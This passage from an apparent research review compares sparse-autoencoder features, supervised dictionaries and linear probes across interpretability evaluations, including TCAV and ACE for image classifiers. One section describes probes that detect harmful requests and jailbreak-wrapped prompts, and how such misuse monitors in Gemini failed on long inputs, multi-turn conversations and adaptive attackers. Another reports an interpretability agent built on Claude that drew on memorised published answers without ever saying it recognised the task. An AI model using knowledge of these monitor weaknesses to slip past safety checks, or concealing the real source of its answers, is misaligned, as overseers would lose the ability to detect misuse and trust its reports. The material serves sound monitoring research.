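A plot of performance against label count is reliable only if the count includes every label a method uses. The study of 113 tasks does well here, since latent selection, fitting and validation all draw on the same n labels. The exception is that Kantamneni and colleagues chose k and the sparsity of the SAEs by average test scores, which they acknowledge as a slight leak. Any effect of this leak should have helped the SAE probes, which still lost.

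Validation labels are the easiest to leave out of a label budget. Álvarez Casado and colleagues' lowest budget is four labelled recordings, but they also used about 120 others, 12 from each of ten validation participants, to decide when to stop training. Both networks used these extra labels, so the comparison between them is fair, but a clinic with only four labelled recordings could not reproduce either score. Álvarez Casado and colleagues state that the validation labels are additional to the budget, but such reporting is often incomplete elsewhere. *When Labels Are Scarce* (Khalal, Fettal and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to find software vulnerabilities with few labels, found that label budgets were often reported incompletely.

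Judged outputs should also count toward the label budget. If a steering method uses AxBench's 70 judged answers to set its strength, a curve that starts at 6 training examples should start at 76. Unlabelled text doesn't need to count, but the compute used to train an SAE on it is worth reporting separately.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Even at 1,024 labels, a dictionary could be useful if it helped probes generalise. A probe that uses a few meaningful latents might ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so keep working when the data change. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with altered texts, and logistic regression generally did better. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French texts because it had learned the English phrase rather than the meaning the task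 tested.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a larger test of the same idea. They trained probes to recognise prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Such a prompt keeps its "harmful" label when the user adds a jailbreak (text meant to get past the model's refusals), whether or not the jailbreak works. To make harmless prompts harder to classify, they wrapped harmful-looking text in an innocent request, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution test used other source datasets, plus two jailbreaks and two innocent wrappers that the probes had not seen in training. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

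A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B was almost perfect everywhere. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ in place of the activation h, and measured how much worse these did:

| | Training | New examples of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the GemmaScope reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
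| Loss with an SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The 0.048 drop in AUROC, from 0.999 to 0.951, means that the probe goes from ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about one of every thousand pairs to about one in twenty. The reconstruction omits or distorts information that matters when the prompts change, though the gap is very small on familiar prompts.

Probes on a few latents had the same weakness. The best single latent could not fit even the training set. With about 20 latents, a probe separated new examples like those in its training set nearly perfectly, but it transferred less well than the linear probe. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

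Smith and colleagues offer only tentative explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or it may be one that the SAE failed to learn. An SAE can also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents does not favor the real ones. The linear probe also benefited from SAE latents, which the researchers had used to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts and remove them before training. Every method was trained on the same 4,046 labels, so the experiment covers only one label budget and cannot show how the methods would compare with 40 labels.

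The team gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result, other negative findings and known faults in SAEs. It kept SAEs as a tool to explore data and generate hypotheses.

### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputes that sparse probing tests how well an SAE has decomposed a model. He argues that even if every latent were exactly one understandable concept and nothing were missing, a probe restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary one. The experiment instead tests the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and that hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is.

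A commenter in the same discussion explained how a good dictionary might lose to a linear probe. Suppose the model has a concept that agrees with the benchmark's harmful-intent labels in 98% of cases. An SAE that recovers this concept exactly will be scored wrong on the other 2%, while a linear probe will fit whatever direction best matches the labels. If the aim is to understand the model, its own concept is the one worth finding. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead of the benchmark's labels, for example whether it will go on to refuse after reading part of a prompt.

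Neel Nanda, a senior member of both projects, replied that this experiment was not his only reason for changing his mind, and that he would have accepted SAEs that performed almost as well as the linear probe. He thinks a large gap suggests that the SAEs lack the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor. According to the reply to a similar objection in the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features, but they do matter to someone who wants to use those features for a practical task, because an SAE that is faithful to the model's concepts but misses the ones people care about is less useful to them.

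The objection is a persuasive defence of SAEs against this test, but it also means the test could not have counted in their favour. If the sparse probes had won, we could have used the same reasoning to conclude that the win showed only a convenient match between the latents and the benchmark.

### Probes in deployment

The same experiment was a practical success for the linear probe. Smith and colleagues expected that these probes could monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. Within a year, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google had deployed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini.

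Their results also qualify the figure of 0.999. On requests for help with cyberattacks, existing probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. Kramár and colleagues solved the length problem with new ways of combining information across tokens, but broad generalisation to multi-turn conversations and adaptive attackers also required diverse training data. A probe that works on new jailbreaks has been tested on only one of the many distribution shifts that occur in real traffic.

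They got the best accuracy with little computation by pairing probes with prompted classifiers, which are language models asked to judge the input. A probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. It could screen every input and pass only doubtful cases to the prompted classifier, which takes more computation. Developers can use this method without knowing how Gemini represents cyberattacks, as long as tests on realistic traffic show that it works.

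### Is ordinary machine learning a fault?

Nanda and colleagues turned this attitude into a research policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They describe how the DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, using measurable proxy tasks to check whether a method helps. Under their rule of "method minimalism", researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing, and design new ones only after those fail.

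On this view, a probe is no worse for being supervised learning. If the task is to flag harmful requests and labelled requests are available, ignoring the labels would only produce a worse classifier. The view claims only that the probe works, so it is compatible with the argument that a supervised win is not evidence of understanding. The policy also guards against mistaking gains on proxy measures for gains on useful tasks. For years, researchers improved SAEs by measures such as reconstruction error, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that these improvements had not clearly carried over to probing.

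Researchers disagree about what success on a proxy task measures. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post written in reply, objects that requiring every method to beat black-box baselines selects for performance, whether or not the methods produce any understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of understanding a network's mechanisms, because knowing them makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Marks, who shares the interest in practical tasks, argues that a linear probe used only as a classifier, without anyone examining its direction, should count as a non-interpretability baseline. A win for such a probe shows that the task needed less interpretability than people thought.

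The harmful-intent experiment supports this last reading. It shows that a few thousand labels are enough to find information about harmful intent in layer 20, where it is easy to read. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it refuses, but the alarm works either way. When accurate labels are plentiful, the method that fits them most directly will usually win, so such tasks are poor tests of whether understanding the model helps.

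Marks expects most of those benefits to come when no available data isolate the thing one wants to detect. His example is a model that might be reporting its own beliefs or repeating what people believe. Both behaviors produce the same answers whenever the people are right, and if those people also supply the labels, no number of labels can distinguish the two.

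## Grading unsupervised features where the true features are known

Researchers need independent knowledge of a model's internal variables to tell whether an SAE has missed one of the model's concepts or has found one that just differs from the benchmark's. Zhang and Wang point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) that researchers can do this kind of check directly, testing whether each latent stands for a single concept, only in synthetic or supervised settings, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model.

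Some researchers have tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on systems whose true features they already know. They train the SAE without labels, then use labels to grade it. If the labels play no part in training, selection or tuning, supervised learning can't explain a good grade. The grade is still only as reliable as the researchers' knowledge of the true features, which may come from earlier experiments on the model, from the rules of a game, or from planting the features in the data themselves.

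### Three attributes and a dictionary of averages

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used indirect object identification, a task that interpretability researchers had already studied closely. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, predicts "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object (IO, here Mary), the subject (S, here John) and the order in which the first clause names them (Pos). Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) published a revised version under the same title, using the same method but reaching a different conclusion about sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

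Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 Small does the task using attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and where. Others turn this into a signal to ignore that name, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Their experiments gave evidence that the model uses the three attributes.

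Makelov and colleagues used the attributes to build a supervised dictionary as a yardstick. For the activation a(p) of one attention head on prompt p, the feature for indirect object x is

u(IO = x) = E[a(p) | IO(p) = x] − E[a(p)]

that is, the head's average activation over prompts with that indirect object, minus its average over all prompts. The features for S and Pos follow the same recipe, and together they reconstruct the activation as

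â(p) = E[a(p)] + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the average over all prompts is (2, 1). The average is (5, 1) for prompts with Mary as indirect object, (2, 3) for prompts with John as subject, and (1, 1) for prompts that name the indirect object first. Subtracting the overall average from each gives the three features, (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0). For a prompt with all three properties, the reconstruction is the overall average plus the three features, or (4, 3).

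Makelov and colleagues again used difference-in-means, with a very large number of labels. They computed the features from 20,000 prompts with three labels each. Nobody had to label the prompts by hand, because a program filled the names into templates.

If no linear classifier can read an attribute from the activations, the recipe's features for it shrink to zero as the data grow. This safeguard stops labels from producing a feature for something absent, but it doesn't cover attributes that are present in the activations and unused by the model. A poor choice of attributes can also fail. When Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by its first, second and third name instead, the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour badly.

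### What the dictionary has to do

The first test asks whether the reconstructions carry the information the model needs. Its measure is the logit difference, the log-probability of the indirect object minus that of the subject, which averages about 3.3 for the unaltered model. For sufficiency, Makelov and colleagues replace the activations with their reconstructions and compute the share of the logit difference that remains. For necessity, they do the reverse and keep only what the dictionary failed to capture:

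a(p) becomes E[a(p)] + (a(p) − â(p))

If the leftover a(p) − â(p) contains nothing useful, this should do as much damage as replacing the activation with its average. The score is

necessity = 1 − |LD_leftover − LD_average| / |LD_unaltered − LD_average|

where LD is the logit difference in each condition. If it were 3.3 for the unaltered model, 0.3 with the average and 0.6 with the leftover added, necessity would be 1 − 0.3/3.0 = 0.9.

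The second test is sparse control. To change Mary to Lucy, subtract Mary's feature and add Lucy's:

a_edited = a(p) − u(IO = Mary) + u(IO = Lucy)

If Lucy's feature is (−2, 0) and the activation is (4.5, 2.5), the edited activation is (−0.5, 2.5). Makelov and colleagues edit a whole group of heads with the same role, then check whether the model predicts the same next token as when those heads receive their real activations from a prompt with Lucy in Mary's place. With the supervised dictionary's edits, the predictions matched more than 80% of the time. For the subject, the predictions often matched without any edit, so the figure is informative mainly for the other two attributes.

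This is a stricter standard than AxBench's, where a judge decided whether an answer contained the concept. Here the correct answer is the model's own response to a changed prompt, and the labels only determine which prompts to compare.

The third test measures whether features have an interpretation that fits their causal role. It uses F1 to compare the prompts on which a feature is active with the prompts that have, say, Mary as indirect object. The supervised dictionary passes automatically, since its features are active exactly when their labels apply. Makelov and colleagues therefore tested it on a harder task, explaining how the heads distribute their attention. An attention score is the product of a query vector and a key vector, so writing both as sums of features splits the score into one term per pair of features.

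Most of these terms were close to zero, and most of the large ones matched the mechanism that Wang and colleagues had described. One exception was in a name mover called L10H0, where the features for the indirect object in the query and the key had a negative product. This suggests that the head lowers its attention to both names and relies on their order to tell them apart. Two other name movers showed no such effect. The labels recorded who received the drink in each sentence, but not how L10H0 uses that information. So a dictionary made entirely from labels helped to find a detail of the mechanism, through an analysis that went well beyond checking whether the dictionary could predict the labels.

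### From falling short to competitive

An SAE has no latent marked "Mary", and several latents may share the job. Makelov and colleagues therefore let the grader search for them. Let a_s be the activation to edit and a_t the activation from the changed prompt. The grader looks for a set R of latents to remove and a set A to add, at most k in total, that minimise

‖ a_s − Σ αᵢuᵢ (over R) + Σ βᵢuᵢ (over A) − a_t ‖

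where uᵢ is the direction latent i writes, and αᵢ and βᵢ are its values on the two prompts. Finding the best sets is computationally hard, so they use a greedy approximation.

The search favors the SAE because it uses a_t, the target activation. Success means that the dictionary contains latents with the right effect, but not that a user could find them without first running the model on the changed prompt. In a second version, the grader uses labels to select latents by their F1 for the names in question.

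An SAE could also pass the test without separating the attributes. If it had one latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, it could make any edit by swapping a single latent, but that swap would replace the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes.

In a May 2024 evaluation, SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they had to change more latents than the supervised dictionary did. SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, often had to change 32 or more latents to have a statistically significant effect, and many of these edits came close to replacing the whole activation.

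As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained an SAE with a frozen random decoder on the task's prompts. It did much worse than an ordinary SAE trained on those prompts, so learning the directions helped. But it did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, so directions learned from general text gave no more control over this task than random directions with an encoder trained on the task's prompts.

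The conclusion changed when the 2025 version added two newer designs, the TopK SAE and the Gated SAE, which decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly it activates. With only two latents changed, both came close to the supervised dictionary's accuracy, especially when the grader could choose any active latents. The standard SAEs remained clearly worse.

This is good evidence that an SAE can separate the attributes, but label information entered the setup in several ways. Makelov and colleagues trained the competitive SAEs on the task's templates, where little varies besides the names, their order, the place and the object, so the SAEs had few other features to find. They set the TopK SAE to three active latents per activation to match the three attributes. For the standard SAEs, they chose the sparsity penalty and the training checkpoint partly by how much of the logit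 difference survived on test prompts, which can't be computed without the right answer. The SAEs never received labels for which prompts mention Mary, but together these choices bring them much closer to the supervised dictionary.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the training data mattered a lot. It used a small model trained on children's stories. Each prompt described a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ended in "both". The supervised features for the animal and the sport controlled the model's predictions almost as well as the real activations did. TopK SAEs trained on the stories in general, rather than on these prompts, could not match that effect even by changing eight latents.

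### Names that the SAE overlooks

Known features can also help explain why an SAE fails. The queries of L10H0 contain the identities of both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the SAEs mostly learned the indirect object. In the best settings, 85% of the indirect-object names had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 10% of the subject names.

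Makelov and colleagues noticed that the supervised features for the indirect object were slightly longer vectors than those for the subject. As they subtracted a larger fraction of the indirect object features from the activations, the SAEs found more subject names. A small difference in size was evidently enough to hide a variable that mattered just as much to the model. The experiment needed the labelled dictionary because it involved turning down one known variable while leaving the other alone.

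SAEs failed in a different way on the order of the names, which has only two values. They regularly split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model whose activations came from two overlapping clouds of points. Even with unlimited data, an SAE with enough latents reached a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, so more training would not correct the split.

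However, an SAE's latents can differ from the labels in harmless ways. A model could represent "Mary" as a general feature for female names plus a small correction for Mary. An SAE that found both parts would describe the model well, and one could still change a name by swapping two latents. But if the female-name feature is much longer than the correction, the latent for Mary points in a very different direction from the supervised feature, so it would fail a cosine similarity test. The control test therefore scores the effect of an edit and leaves the choice of latents open.

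### Larger models

The method requires knowing where in the model the attributes matter, and Makelov and colleagues took those locations from Wang and colleagues' study. It also requires a separate SAE at each location. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) replaced both requirements with automatic steps.

1. Take 250 pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as the indirect object.
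2. For each connection between two attention heads, estimate how much the logit difference would change if the connection carried its activation from the other prompt:

effect ≈ (e_other − e_original) · ½(g_original + g_other)

Here e is the activation passing through the connection and g the gradient, which measures how quickly the logit difference changes with e. If e is a single number that changes by 2 and the gradients are 0.4 and 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.6.

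3. Keep the connections with the largest average effects, and build a supervised dictionary from the outputs of the heads that feed them.
4. Take an SAE trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Select its active latents that point most nearly in the direction of a head's output, and combine them to reconstruct that output as closely as possible.

The third step changes the supervised dictionary only by giving each feature a weight fitted to each activation, because outside the names task an attribute may be present to different degrees.

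On the original task, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity, and over 90% of its edits succeeded. Venhoff and colleagues then tried an induction task, in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the text, on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. The supervised scores were above 0.9, and more than 80% of edits succeeded. The SAEs did worse throughout, though larger SAEs generally did better than smaller ones. In one group of connections in Gemma-2-2B, changing 16 latents produced the right prediction in 40% to 50% of cases, compared with none without an edit.

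These SAEs were trained on general text, like the weaker ones in the GPT-2 experiments, so the two studies agree. But the SAEs were also trained to reconstruct the whole residual stream, while step four of SAGE uses them to reconstruct the output of one head. This mismatch may explain some of the shortfall. The supervised dictionary doesn't have this problem, because it is built directly from the heads' outputs.

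### Chess and Othello

Board games provide labels for a much larger set of variables. Karvonen and colleagues, as described by Venhoff and colleagues, evaluated SAEs on models of chess and Othello. The moves so far determine the position, so a program can label every square without error. According to Makelov and colleagues, the labelled features included simple strategic configurations as well as the contents of squares.

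Karvonen and colleagues introduced two measures. Coverage is the proportion of predefined features that the SAE captures. Board reconstruction measures how well one can recover the state of the game from the latents. In Othello, we could define 128 features, one for a black disc and one for a white disc on each of the 64 squares. If the latents captured 96 of them, coverage would be 75%.

Coverage and reconstruction can disagree. Suppose one latent is active only when d3 and e3 are both black, and another only when d3 is black and e3 is white. If each is active in half of the positions where d3 is black, each detects "black on d3" with a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so coverage is poor. But d3 is black whenever either latent is active, so the two together reconstruct the square perfectly. High reconstruction with low coverage therefore suggests that the SAE has kept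 the information but divided it up differently from the labels.

The rules guarantee that the labels are true of the board, but not that the model uses them. The model might instead record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. The latents for that concept would match "black on d3" on half of the turns and contradict it on the others, so the SAE would get a low grade even though it described the model correctly. Makelov and colleagues raise this general concern about board-game evaluations. Their own attributes are less vulnerable to it because they had to pass causal tests before being used for grading. A board-game evaluation could include a similar test by changing one square's feature inside the model and checking whether the model's moves then fit the altered board.

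### Sixteen thousand planted features

Synthetic data remove this doubt, since the experimenter writes the features into the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate each activation as

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is off) and b is a constant offset. They pack 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The features also have some of the structure one expects in language. A few are common and most are rare, some tend to occur together, and about two-thirds belong to trees in which a specific feature, like "golden retriever", can be on only when a more general one, like "dog", is on. About 34 features are active at a time.

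They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations. To grade the SAEs, they paired each latent with the true feature whose direction was most similar to the direction the latent writes, then computed an F1 score for how well the latent's activity matched the feature's. They also measured the average cosine similarity between latents and features under the best one-to-one matching.

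The best F1, about 0.88, came from Matryoshka SAEs. These have to reconstruct the activation several times, each time from a larger group of latents, which encourages the first latents to learn general concepts. An F1 of 0.88 could mean that a latent misses 12 of every 100 occurrences of its feature and that 12 of every 100 of its activations are false alarms. Logistic-regression probes, trained on labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, had a mean F1 of 0.974. (Their mean AUROC was 0.9999. When positives are rare, AUROC barely registers errors that have a visible effect on F1.)

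The comparison is slightly uneven. The probes were scored on a fixed list of common features, while each SAE latent was scored only on the feature it matched best, so features without a latent did not lower the SAE's score. However, some of the latents' features may have been rarer than those on the probes' list, and therefore harder to detect.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that concepts are directions that add together, and the benchmark's data is built that way, so an SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. The SAEs fell short even under these conditions, which weakens the common defence of SAEs that language models may not represent concepts as directions.

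Part of the failure, though, comes from the small size of the SAEs. With four features for every latent, an SAE can lower its reconstruction loss by mixing several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size on purpose, because they believe SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. They regard learning clean features under these conditions as the problem to solve. If that belief is wrong for some model, the benchmark is harder than the real task in this respect.

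The planted features also made it possible to see that a method with good reconstruction can recover features poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each chosen to best fit what is left of the activation. They had the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs got better at reconstructing the activations but worse at recovering the features. The other designs got worse at reconstruction, as expected. On a language model, where researchers can check the reconstruction but not the true features, the Matching Pursuit SAEs would have looked like they were improving.

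A synthetic benchmark can favour whichever design shares its assumptions. Matryoshka SAEs suit data in which specific concepts depend on general ones, and SynthSAEBench contains thousands of such features. However, Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how deep these hierarchies went, and earlier tests on language models had also favoured them. But when the strength of each feature varied more, the oldest design, which penalises the sum of the latents' sizes, matched the true directions best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows which settings would match a language model, and that real activations may have structure that nobody has thought to include.

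### When the grader becomes a trainer

Makelov and colleagues suggest using their test to tune SAEs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer theirs as a target for new designs. These are sensible uses, but the labels then help choose the SAE as well as grade it. In the 2025 experiments on indirect objects, four sparsity settings and 14 checkpoints gave 56 candidates for each design at each location. Choosing the best by its task score would use less than 6 bits of information from the labels. That is too little to teach an SAE a list of names, but it may be enough to pick out a run that happens to suit the task, just as Locatello and colleagues could pick out a lucky image model with a hundred labelled pictures.

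With synthetic data, the experimenter can easily draw new feature directions after tuning, change the correlations and trees, and grade the design again. Success on the new data can't come from having fitted the old directions, though it could still depend on assumptions that both sets of data share. The experimenter can't redraw the features of GPT-2 Small, so the equivalent precaution for language models is to tune on some tasks and grade on others. SAGE makes this easier because it finds the relevant locations without a published study of each task.

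### An interpreter that has read the answers

Published studies can leak in another way when a language model does the interpreting. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They told the agent which components took part in each of six tasks that other researchers had already analysed, including indirect object identification. The agent ran experiments on each component and described its role, and Claude then grouped the components by function. GPT-5 tried to match the descriptions to the published ones. By this measure, the agent seemed competitive with the human experts.

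Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude for information about the indirect object task without giving it any experimental results, and it listed heads and their roles from the published study. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised the study. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary and still made mistakes, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed the problem. A method that is supposed to work out the labels from experiments can therefore get the published ones from the interpreting model's training data.

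To find out how much the agent depended on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy:

(1 − α) · result + α · shuffled result

The agent's accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise but fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone can't explain its success, because noise would make little difference to an agent that was only reciting. It is less clear why accuracy held up at moderate noise. The agent may have been relying on memory, or the pattern in the results may have remained visible through the noise.

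The published answers can also be unreliable. Researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

They therefore propose a score that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. They exchange the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately those that determine what it outputs, and measure how much each exchange changes the model's predictions. They average the two changes to get the distance between the heads. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a grouping scores well if heads are closer to members of their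 own group than to those of the nearest other group.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28 and the agent's averaged 0.03. The agent's better-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the experts', but there was almost no such relation on the same task in Pythia-160M. The score covers only the grouping, so it can indicate that two heads belong together but not whether "name mover" correctly describes what they do.

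## Image classifiers: concepts supplied by users and concepts found automatically

Before SAEs, researchers studying image classifiers had two ways to choose which concepts to look for. In one, a user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and asks whether a classifier relies on it. In the other, an algorithm groups the classifier's activations and people interpret the groups afterwards. The user-supplied approach needs labels from the start, but it uses them for a different purpose than the labelled methods in AxBench.

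### Asking a classifier about stripes

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether a trained network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst takes these steps.

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The unit vector v at right angles to its boundary, on the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
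3. For each zebra photograph x, with activation f(x), compute how fast the zebra score h rises as the activation moves along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

4. Report the TCAV score, which is the fraction of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0.

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises with each entry of the activation. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra photographs have the gradients (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (−1, 2) and (0.5, −1). The derivatives along v are 2.0, 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. Only the signs matter, so the photograph with 0.2 counts as much as the one with 2.0.

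Any two sets of photographs produce a concept activation vector (CAV), even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the linear classifier many times, typically 500, against different random batches, and use a t-test to check that the mean score differs from 0.5. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept.

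TCAV needs few examples of a concept. With 30 photographs per concept from an image search engine, it identified "arms" as more important to the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts tested. It also found "female" highly relevant to the "apron" class, although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

### Does the argument about supervised learning apply?

A CAV is the direction of an ordinary probe, and any supervised learner could find one from the same photographs. But the TCAV score measures how another model's zebra score responds to v, not how well v detects stripes. That model learned from class labels, with no label for stripes. The striped photographs only define the concept being tested, and a learner that had them without the zebra classifier could not compute the TCAV score. The argument's second premise therefore fails for the TCAV score, though it still holds for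 the linear classifier's accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also checked some TCAV results against an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. In one training set the captions always named the class, and in the others a random word replaced some or all of them. Accuracy on pictures without captions indicated whether each network had relied on the image or the caption, and TCAV scores closely followed that accuracy. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

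The answer can still concern a concept other than the one the user intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the three most similar showed pinstripes. A CAV reflects whatever its examples have in common, so one made from photographs of striped animals may raise the zebra score because of the animals rather than the stripes.

Repeated training does not remove this problem, because only the random batch changes. It may not even reject a meaningless concept. In the layer just before the class scores, the zebra score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so every photograph has the same gradient and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the "concept" is a fixed set of random photographs, and v is its mean activation minus that of a random batch. The TCAV score is then 1 whenever the fixed set has the higher average zebra score.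 If the fixed set's average is one standard deviation above that of a typical batch, the TCAV score is 1 in about 84% of runs. Over 500 runs, a mean of 0.84 has a standard error of 0.016, so the meaningless concept passes easily. A stricter control would compare the striped photographs with many random sets, each used as the concept.

### Letting an algorithm choose the concepts

TCAV can test only the concepts that a user thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the user's examples with ones found by an algorithm called ACE.

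1. Take 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize every segment to the network's input size and record its activation in a late layer.
3. Group the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, which looks for the cluster centres μ that minimise

Σⱼ ‖hⱼ − μ_c(j)‖²

where hⱼ is the activation of segment j and c(j) is its cluster. Keep the 40 segments nearest each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.

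4. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, with its segments as the concept examples.

The most important concept for basketball photographs was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. A TCAV user would have discovered that jerseys mattered only by thinking to test for them.

ACE used no jersey labels, but it relied on human supervision in other ways. It used class labels to gather the basketball photographs, and it measured similarity between segments with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues also compared several layers and clustering methods, chose the ones that gave the best results, and named the cluster "jersey" based on their own reading of it.

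They then asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six image segments. The participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. In another test, participants preferred a cluster to random segments of the same class 95.6% of the time. When asked to describe the cluster in one word, an average of 56% gave the most common answer or a synonym. These results show that the clusters make sense to people, but not that the network uses them, because any segments that look alike would pass these tests.

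Two further experiments tested how the network used the concepts. Removing a class's five most important concepts from photographs made the network misclassify over 80% of those it had previously got right. Ghorbani and colleagues then pasted segments of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. The concepts were therefore often enough for the network to identify the class without the object's overall shape.

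ACE sometimes returned concepts that looked like duplicates to a person, such as wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces. Merging them would make the explanation tidier but would be a mistake if the network treats them differently. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether it does.

### From clusters to dictionaries

A review, *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), lists clustering and matrix factorisation as the two prominent ways to find concepts in activations. Matrix factorisation stacks the activations as the rows of a matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

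A ≈ UD

Each row of D is a concept's direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one image segment. K-means is the special case where every row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If stripes have the direction (1, 0) and grass has the direction (0, 1), a segment with the activation (2, 3) is 2 parts stripes and 3 parts grass, whereas K-means assigns the whole segment to one cluster.

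An SAE has the same form, with its latents' values as U and its dictionary as D. Like SAEs, clustering and matrix factorisation need no concept labels for fitting and don't provide names for the concepts they find.

### Building a classifier from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for named concepts, such as stripes or hooves, and then computes a weighted sum of those scores for each class. A user can see how much "stripes" contributed to "zebra", or change the "stripes" score and see how the prediction changes.

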